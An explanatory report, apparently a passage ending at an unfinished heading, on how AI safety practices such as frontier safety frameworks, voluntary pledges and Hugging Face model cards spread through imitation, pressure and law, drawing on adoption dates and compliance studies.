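# How AI Safety Practices Spread: Imitation, Pressure and Legal Mandates

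## What counts as a safety norm, and how to tell imitation from mandate

AI safety practices are the routines companies follow to find and limit the harm their AI systems might do. A company may test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, publish an account of the model's weaknesses, or notify an authority when something goes wrong. Before August 2025, almost no law in Europe or the United States required developers of large general-purpose models to do any of this, though several did much of it anyway. Since then, duties under the European Union's AI Act have begun to apply, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, discusses these laws.

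Knowing how safety practices spread helps people who want to promote a new one decide where to start. They should begin by convincing two or three respected companies if developers mostly copy each other, or with a legislature if developers mostly wait until the law requires a change.

An operational safety norm is a shared expectation about what a competent developer does to manage risk, specific enough that an outsider can see whether the developer did it. For example, "publish the results of dangerous-capability tests on the day of release" is specific enough, unlike "take safety seriously". The underlying idea comes from social science. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" separates norms from business strategies.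 A company that documents its models because customers pay more for documented ones is following a business strategy. Documentation becomes a norm once other people think worse of a company that skips it.

The best evidence of a norm often comes from people who break it. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States, which kept land mines in South Korea and went to some trouble to explain why. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that releases a model without the usual safety document and feels obliged to give a reason. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to produce, since otherwise any common habit would count as its own explanation. They note that a norm always looks good to the people promoting it, which is a reason not to treat the popularity of a safety practice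 as a sign that it works.

Four practices come up repeatedly in developers' accounts of their safety work and in arguments about regulating it:

- Model documentation means publishing a standard document on a model's intended use, performance and limits (a model card), or a fuller one that also covers safety testing (a system card).
- Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do.
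- Incident reporting means telling an authority, a shared database or the public about harm, or a near miss, that involved an AI system.
- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### The scale from habit to enforced duty

In bottom-up spread, developers adopt a practice because of peer influence, professional opinion, staff movement or reputation, and no one can order them to. In top-down rulemaking, a legislature, regulator or ministry requires the practice and can punish developers that refuse. Most real cases fall between the two, so it helps to distinguish the intermediate types.

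| Rung | What it is | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's habit | Staff do it because their team works that way | Nothing from outside the firm |
| Published policy | The firm tells the public that it does it | Embarrassment when outsiders notice a lapse |
| Joint pledge | Several firms promise the same thing together | Reproach from the press and the other signatories |
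| Technical standard | A standards body writes down how to do it | A certificate, where one exists |
| Gatekeeper rule | A private body makes it a condition of something the developer wants | A customer, a platform listing, a journal publication |
| Statute | A legislature makes it a legal duty | Legal liability, once somebody has the power to pursue it |
| Enforced duty | An authority checks, and acts on what it finds | Orders, fines, loss of a market |

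The rungs are ordered by how formally others can punish a developer for refusing, not by how much refusing harms the developer. Losing a large customer may cost a developer far more than a fine would.

A legal duty can apply before regulators can enforce it, as happened with the EU's AI Act. Gao Ya (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that duties on providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For those twelve months, a provider could break the Act without risking a Commission fine. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

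The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, quickly used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as the lawyer Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October the EU's rules faced a first enforcement test over incidents at AI labs, as Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). California's statute is at an earlier stage. A year after it passed, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were still writing, in *Trust but Verify*, about the choices the state had to make in implementing it.

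A practice can also be on two rungs at once. The AI Act's duty to label AI-generated content took effect in August 2026, and around the same time the Commission published the first signatories of a voluntary code on how to label it. Gao counts more than 180 organisations on the list, including OpenAI. Signing is a pledge, but signatories that fall under the Act also have a legal reason to sign.

### Three pressures and a life cycle

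*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) is the sociology paper usually taken as the starting point for explaining why a company would adopt any of these practices without being ordered to. It examines why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as each tries to change for its own reasons, and it identifies three pressures.

Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on. In 1939 an amendment to the US Social Security Act required state and local governments to hire on merit for any job administering the programme's funds, and from 1940 many of them probably adopted civil service rules to comply. The definition quoted in a glossary from the CPCRN, an American cancer prevention research network, includes informal pressure as well as law, so a big customer's demands would count.

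Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy others when nobody is sure what works. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of Japan, whose government sent officials in the late nineteenth century to study the courts, army and police in France and the navy and postal system in Britain. Mimetic pressure seems likely in AI safety, because no developer knows how much testing is enough and a competitor's published policy is at least a starting point.

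They use "normative pressure" narrowly, for pressure that comes from professions, whose members train together and carry the same ideas of good work into every organisation that hires them. Finnemore and Sikkink describe such a case in the cleanup of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

All three pressures make organisations resemble each other, so we cannot tell from resemblance alone which one was at work. According to Boxenbaum's literature review, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, many empirical studies treated similarity as a cause of diffusion, whereas the original theory treated it as a possible outcome. Two safety frameworks might have the same headings because their authors once worked for the same employer, because the organisations used the same legal adviser, or because both drew on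 the same draft bill.

DiMaggio and Powell explain why organisations converge. Finnemore and Sikkink add a sequence, the norm life cycle, in which the reasons for adoption change over time. A norm emerges when committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group to accept it. Then it cascades, as others follow because they want to conform, look legitimate and think well of themselves. Finally, people internalise it and stop arguing about it.

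Women's suffrage is their fullest example. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early American women's rights meeting, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some later adopters faced no domestic pressure at all. The reasons for adoption therefore changed over time.

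The turning point came when about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink think this rarely happens earlier. The ban on land mines fits this pattern too. Sixty states, again roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 committed to the Ottawa treaty that December. It also matters which states adopt. France and Britain made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none, though the ban spread even without the United States.

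It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI. A third of a dozen leading developers is four companies, and it would be odd if the fourth adopter reliably set off a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it, and that many norms never get that far. Their account of law, which can enter at different points, does carry over. They argue that most norms have to be written into formal rules before they tip, but that suffrage tipped without this.

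### Adoption, implementation and effect

Adoption means that an organisation says it follows a practice, implementation means that it does follow it, and effect means that harm falls as a result. For example, a developer that announces a red-teaming programme has adopted the practice. It has implemented it if the testers get access to the real system early enough for engineers to act on what they find. The programme has an effect only if fewer people are harmed than would have been without it.

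A practice can be widely adopted but poorly followed, and have little effect. Announcing it takes little effort, and anyone with a web browser can check the announcement. Following through takes staff time, may delay a launch, and mostly happens where outsiders cannot look. Effect is even harder to check, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the practice. Pressure, whether from peers or regulators, therefore tends to fall on the part people can see. Sociologists call it decoupling when a formal policy exists for show while work goes on unchanged.

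Norms and attitudes can also affect how organisations respond to legal mandates. *Ritual conformity to the Americans with disabilities act*, a study of how employers responded to the 1990 US law on disability discrimination, found signs of both coercive and normative pressure behind what it calls ritual conformity. Employers who did not comply were also more likely to be uncomfortable about hiring someone with a past psychiatric hospitalisation, so compliance was linked to attitudes even though the law applied regardless of them. Governments can also be slow to follow their own rules. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up the supervisory bodies for the AI Act, but Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of the required single contact point.

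A safety practice can also fail after it is fully implemented. A developer could sincerely red-team every model and still have no effect on safety because it tested for the wrong dangers.

### What adoption dates can and cannot show

Adoption dates alone cannot separate imitation from mandate. A company that adopts a practice before any law requires it is not obeying the law, but it may be acting voluntarily because it expects a mandate. This is called anticipatory compliance, and in AI the warning period can be long. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, announced amendments that turned the California state senator's bill, SB 53, into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The bill became law that autumn. A developer that published its first safety framework in August 2025 did so before any Californian mandate,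 but after having a month to read the draft.

Law can spread a practice that it never requires. The US civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but did not order employers to set up grievance procedures for non-union staff. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced personnel practices in 52 American organisations using event-history analysis, a method that estimates what makes an organisation more likely to adopt a practice at a given moment. Formal grievance procedures spread anyway, which Edelman attributes to a new legal climate that made arbitrary management look illegitimate. A test that only checks whether adoption came before a legal requirement would count this as voluntary and miss the law's influence.

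Judging a standard's effect is also difficult because adopters may have been different to begin with. *Contrasting Institutional and Game theoretic models to explain the Adoption Process*, a paper on the quality-management standard ISO 9000, sets out the logic. Ideally, only good performers adopt a standard, because it lets them stand out from poor ones. Adopters will then outperform non-adopters even if the standard itself does nothing. If instead pressure leads everyone to adopt, the standard no longer distinguishes good performers from poor ones. Similarly, a finding that AI companies with safety frameworks have fewer incidents might only mean that careful companies write frameworks.

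A simple measure of timing is still useful, within limits. The pre-mandate adoption share is the number of organisations that adopted before any mandate, divided by the number that eventually adopted. Suppose there are twenty developers, two adopt a practice each year by copying others, and a law that takes effect at the start of year 4 makes the rest adopt it. In one version nobody expects the law, and in the other the bill becomes public at the start of year 3.

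| New adopters | Law comes as a surprise | Developers see the law coming |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Year 4 (law in force) | 14 | 8 |
| Pre-mandate adoption share | 6 of 20, or 30% | 12 of 20, or 60% |

Developers copied one another at the same rate in both versions, yet the expected law doubles the share. Moving the cut-off back to the day the bill became public gives 4 of 20, or 20%, which is too low because two of the eight developers who adopted in year 3 would have done so without the bill. Giving both figures is more honest than choosing one. Even then, a norm cascade could explain the jump in year 3 without any bill, if cascades start once a third of developers have adopted, because the seventh of the twenty adopted that year.

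The share has other weaknesses. It rises when legislators are slow. If two companies a year copied the practice and there were no law until year 11, it would reach 100%. It can fall if companies wait to learn what the final law will require before adopting the practice. Where a practice is still spreading, as in AI, the number of eventual adopters is a guess.

Companies that the law doesn't cover provide better evidence. SB 53 is aimed at the largest developers, so a small one that published a framework in the same months was more likely to be copying, unless it expected to grow into the law's scope. The documents' wording can also help show whether a framework was modelled on a rival's, which it may follow point by point, or on the clauses of a bill.

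## How safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve

Of the practices that AI developers follow, the frontier safety framework has the best-documented history. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other developers had published theirs by the end of February 2025. No law required any of them to. Companies may have copied one another, but governments also took an interest in the idea almost from the start, and most of the twelve published only after promising the British and South Korean governments that they would.

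### What a framework commits a developer to

A framework consists largely of conditional promises, called if-then commitments. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold), explains how it will test for that ability (an evaluation), and lists the protections it must have before going further (required safeguards). METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It also wanted developers to commit to pausing if their protections were not ready and to letting outsiders check whether they had kept their promises.

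METR's example is a model that could coach an amateur through building a biological weapon. Users might ask for that help and get it, so the model needs highly reliable refusals and monitoring before anyone uses it, including the developer's staff. Thieves might also copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without those safeguards. A developer that cannot prevent such theft should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models of that kind until its security improves.

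Anthropic filled in this outline with particulars. Take a new model under the version of its policy in force from May 2025 to February 2026:

1. Anthropic owed the model a full assessment if it was at least four times ahead of the last one assessed in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Six months' worth of further tuning also triggered one.
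2. Testers checked whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
3. If it could, it had crossed a threshold called CBRN-3, and Anthropic had to apply a stricter package of protections against misuse and theft, called ASL-3.
4. If the security half of that package was not ready, Anthropic could not train another model as capable as this one, and had to pause any training run that reached the same level.

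METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which collects extracts from all the frameworks, includes the wording of the threshold. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the testing triggers and the pause. Anthropic dropped the pause as a unilateral promise in February 2026.

A promise of this form is easy to agree to, even for people who expect different futures. METR meant it to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. A company that thinks the dangerous abilities are decades off gives up nothing today by making it.

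### The order of events

Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. METR published its general proposal a week later, but it had already been consulting several parties on the idea, so we can't infer who influenced whom from the order of publication. METR credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It thought more than one developer could realistically have a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

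Officials were already interested. In July 2023 the White House had persuaded seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to sign eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting. A footnote in METR's proposal cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and a California state senator's press release, both of which discussed responsible scaling. Around its Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government advocated what it called responsible capability scaling. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the government, Anthropic described its policy as unilateral and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt one.

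OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, on the opening day of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, as the British government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents and follows the if-then pattern closely. Signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

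The dates in this table come from Zhu's collection of every public version of the twelve frameworks. The last two columns measure time from July 2025, when the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models, and September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53.

| Developer | First version | Seoul pledge (21 May 2024) | EU code | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Sept 2023 | 245 days before | 22 months before | 24 months before |
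| OpenAI | 18 Dec 2023 | 155 days before | 19 months before | 21 months before |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 4 days before | 14 months before | 16 months before |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 27 days after | 13 months before | 15 months before |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 42 days after | 12 months before | 14 months before |
| Meta | 3 Feb 2025 | 258 days after | 5 months before | 7 months before |
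| G42 | 6 Feb 2025 | 261 days after | 5 months before | 7 months before |
| Microsoft | 8 Feb 2025 | 263 days after | 5 months before | 7 months before |
| Amazon | 9 Feb 2025 | 264 days after | 5 months before | 7 months before |
| xAI (draft) | 10 Feb 2025 | 265 days after | 5 months before | 7 months before |
| Cohere | 11 Feb 2025 | 266 days after | 5 months before | 7 months before |
| NVIDIA | 17 Feb 2025 | 272 days after | 5 months before | 7 months before |

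The share of companies that published a safety framework before it was mandated depends on what counts as the mandate. All twelve had published before the EU code and the California law. Three (25%) had published before the Seoul pledge, which was unenforceable, only Anthropic (8%) had before the Bletchley summit, and none had before the White House commitments. The cutoff could also be 1 August 2024, when the EU's AI Act entered into force, although its duties for these companies' models were postponed by a year. Five (42%) had published by then.

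Even the 100% figure is slightly uncertain, because xAI's first version was a draft and xAI published the final one on 20 August 2025, after the EU code. The number of eventual adopters is also still growing, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy of this kind in December 2026.

All twelve developers published their frameworks before they had a legal duty to, but the dates don't prove that the later ones were copying Anthropic. After Magic's policy, no new developer published one for seven months, and then seven did in fifteen days. Copying alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, but the Paris deadline explains it well. Some of the seven may also have been anticipating the AI Act.

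Magic, a start-up building coding models, is probably the best example of plain imitation. It wasn't among the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, and according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added further signatories only in February 2025. Magic had published its safety policy seven months earlier. The policy covers "autonomous replication and adaptation", the phrase METR used in 2023 for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

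Governments seem to have had a lot of influence on when companies published their frameworks, and much less on what they wrote in them. The if-then structure in the Seoul text had appeared eight months earlier in METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy.

### Who carried the idea between companies

METR is the most visible organization helping safety frameworks spread. Besides its original proposal, it has written example frameworks that a developer could adapt. On its web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which indexes the published frameworks, it also invites AI labs to get in touch for help. Two companies that take METR's advice could end up with similar frameworks without reading each other's.

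Outside experts have also helped write some frameworks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study that graded G42 and the other eleven companies, disclosed this contribution. G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That could reflect good advice, or SaferAI's contributors may have known what its graders would look for.

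The effect of staff movement is harder to establish. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Christiano had worked there too before founding the organisation that METR grew out of. Dan Hendrycks, who spoke for xAI at Seoul as its safety adviser, also runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. These people clearly knew each other's thinking, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional pressure would predict, but that doesn't show that any of them brought a particular clause from one organisation to another.

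Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. All six members have published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 or later. But the members are also among the richest and most closely watched developers, so they might well have published frameworks without the Forum.

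If developers were copying, their frameworks should resemble each other, and METR has checked this. In December 2025 it looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
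| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine elements, while Cohere's includes four. METR checked only whether each element was present, so a vague sentence could count as much as a precise one.

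Some developers left out the elements that give an if-then commitment its force. All twelve have a process for changing the policy, but only eight set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Most of the frameworks concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but Cohere, which mostly sells to businesses, wrote about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It explained that studies of risks such as self-replication were not yet mature enough to rely on. Cohere had promised at Seoul to publish a framework for severe risks, but the framework it published mostly covers other kinds of risk.

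### Frameworks in China

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the commitments at Seoul, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of the others a substantial limitation of industry-led efforts. 01.AI and Minimax signed later. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the three has published a safety framework.

One reason may be that Chinese developers already had a regulator to satisfy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes rules from August 2023 that require providers of certain public-facing generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments mainly cover content, discrimination and privacy, with little on catastrophic risk. They involve only the company and the state, so a developer can comply fully without publishing anything.

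In China, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed joint safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, promising to assess models before release and to red-team them. An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Neither version required the companies to publish thresholds.

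The if-then structure reached China mainly through a research institute. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, released a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, had already welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British government's press release. The laboratory has since used the framework to assess risks, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round. State guidance is heading the same way. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, includes principles for grading risks and makes preventing loss of control a governing principle.

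Companies' public reporting has lagged far behind. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have tested more than they published. The total also includes releases from 2021, before anyone had written a framework, and the report gives no matching figure for American companies.

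DeepSeek published its policy on its website on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that it sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These four categories match those in the EU's code of practice almost word for word. Few of the twelve earlier frameworks cover manipulation. DeepSeek also calls the whole subject "systemic risk", which is the AI Act's term. DeepSeek's drafters seem to have worked from the European code more than from any rival's framework, though Chinese guidance covers some of the same ground.

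### Whether companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the pledge, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company met them. Two of the researchers independently assigned all 480 scores. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

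OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 52% in Wang and colleagues' final published version. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Most of the commitments didn't require them to publish evidence, and a company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. Some high scores are also too generous. Companies that make no image or audio models got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which companies would want to do anyway to sell them.

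The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge changed behaviour less than the scores suggest. Quality-management standards have the same problem, because good performers may be the first to sign up.

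The easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check is whether a company published a framework by the deadline. Ten of the original sixteen had done so by the end of the Paris summit, counting xAI's draft. METR lists six signatories that have never published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework is about AI on its own devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each component of the promise shortly after the deadline and found that most of the sixteen had fallen short on at least one, including Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks.

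Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave lower marks for wording like "may consider" than for firm commitments. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The researchers describe the benchmark as aspirational, and the scores don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

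For the newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies' conduct in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also criticised four of the leading developers for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

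### What the pledges were worth

The first argument for joint pledges is the text they produce. Before Seoul, a company that wanted a framework could work from three rivals' documents, and a company that didn't want one could ignore them. Afterwards there was a short list of what a framework should contain, with a date and the names of the companies that had agreed to it. Critics could then check each company against its own promise, as the Midas Project did. Legislators could also build on the list, and both the EU code and California's law now call for frameworks. At Seoul, Hendrycks predicted that the commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

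The publication record gives some support to this view. Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, published none in the period that Stelling and colleagues covered. The comparison is weak because companies chose whether to sign. Still, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in the same nine days, which is hard to explain without a deadline.

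Sceptics point out that companies face little penalty for breaking a pledge. Those that missed the Seoul deadline faced only some criticism, and the same was true of earlier promises. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

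The wording also gave signatories leeway. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company behind the leaders could sign without taking on much. The version that companies signed that September fixed this by referring to each company's own most advanced model. The Seoul text brought the problem back by defining frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company such as Inflection could argue that it had no frontier models and therefore didn't need to write a framework.

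On the day of the announcement, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that the commitment was about the best one could hope for, short of every company committing to a specific policy. But he also complained that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them. People mostly noticed whether a company had a safety plan. That gives companies a good reason to publish a plan and much less reason to make it demanding.

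Companies' frameworks score much lower than they would if the companies had copied one another's best ideas. Stelling and colleagues use the term "peer ceiling" for the score a company would get if it adopted the strongest existing provision on every criterion. That ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Copying should be easiest there because it requires no scientific advance. Any company could appoint an executive responsible for risk and describe the job in its framework, but of the twelve developers, only Anthropic has described such a role in detail.

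## How model cards spread through templates and platforms

Model cards began as a research proposal in 2018 and became the default on the largest site for sharing models. They now accompany more than a million models, largely because software generates the first draft. By comparison, only a dozen or so companies have written safety frameworks, which each company has to draft itself. EU law now requires documentation containing much of the same information as model cards.

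### What the first template asked for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. They were responding to faults that people had noticed only after companies deployed models. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face, and later helped show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

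The template's nine sections start with basic facts such as the developer, version and licence, then cover intended use, including uses the developer advises against (an idea from warning labels on food and toys). Later sections cover the data, test results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats. The main demand is that developers report performance separately for different groups, such as older women or people with darker skin, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. The US Food and Drug Administration had required similar breakdowns in clinical trials since 1998, so the voluntary template had a legal precedent in another field.

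Mitchell and colleagues gave developers the most leeway on information about training data, which they wrote "may not be possible to provide in practice". They couldn't make anyone fill in the rest of the template, but they hoped developers would want to, because customers could then compare models and choose the one that suited them.

### How the upload software writes a card

Hugging Face, whose website hosts models that anyone can download, shows each model's description file under the label "Model card", whatever the file contains. Margaret Mitchell, the proposal's first author, moved there from Google and in 2022 co-wrote the company's *Model Card Guidebook*. The *Guidebook* introduced a new default template, an annotated version and a tool for people who don't program. Mitchell brought the idea with her, whereas a clause in a safety framework can rarely be traced to someone changing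 jobs.

Hugging Face's *Sharing*, a guide for developers, describes the usual way to publish a model:

1. The developer trains the model with Hugging Face's software and switches on a setting for uploading it.
2. When training ends, one command creates a page for the model and uploads the files.
3. The same command adds the training settings and results to the model card.

The software can't fill in the rest of a model card. In one unedited card on Hugging Face, nearly every field reads "[More Information Needed]". The field for recommendations about risk contains a ready-made sentence that users should be made aware of the model's risks, biases and limitations, but the card doesn't name any. Another card on the site, from January 2026, contains a hidden instruction for the developer to proofread and complete it.

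Hugging Face has chosen not to adopt a gatekeeper rule requiring a completed card to publish a model. *Building a model card*, part of its online course, says cards are "not a requirement when publishing models".

### How many models have cards, and what is in them

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) counted the non-empty cards on Hugging Face in July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed a snapshot from October 2022, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed a far larger one.

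| Snapshot | Models | Share with a card | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 55,280 | 40% | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 43% | Liang and colleagues |
| 2025 | 1.86 million | 67% | Laufer and colleagues |

(Liang and colleagues' text says 44.2% for October 2022, but their own counts, 32,111 cards for 74,970 models, give 42.8%.)

The share of models with cards rose without a legal mandate, even as the site grew about twenty-five-fold. But some of the new cards are little more than the software's draft. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of models adapted from another model had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These cards were about half as long as the original model's, which may be partly reasonable, since a reader can look up the original.

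Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads in Liang and colleagues' data. Liang and colleagues searched the 32,111 cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Over time, the training section became more common and most of the others became rarer.

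Two older studies, in which people read the cards, show how little many of them covered before the 2022 template. Of the 378 cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read, only 0.3% had a section on ethical considerations. About half had a heading for intended use but often left it blank. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on Mitchell's template. The 50 from Hugging Face covered about as much as project descriptions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that never mentioned model cards.

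The newest evidence suggests that the template hasn't changed this much. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a tool that extracts documentation from model pages on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It found technical limitations for 16.7% of them, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%, and a meaningful description for only 211 models. The tool found no statements of intended use at all, so it clearly misses some documentation and the true figures are probably higher. Liang and colleagues also measured a share of cards, whereas these are shares of well-used models. Still, there is no clear improvement in these numbers.

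Smaller recent studies found gaps too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards chosen for variety. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and test results, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 models by hand and found significant gaps even in the non-optional parts of cards, and only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

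### The experiment with 42 cards

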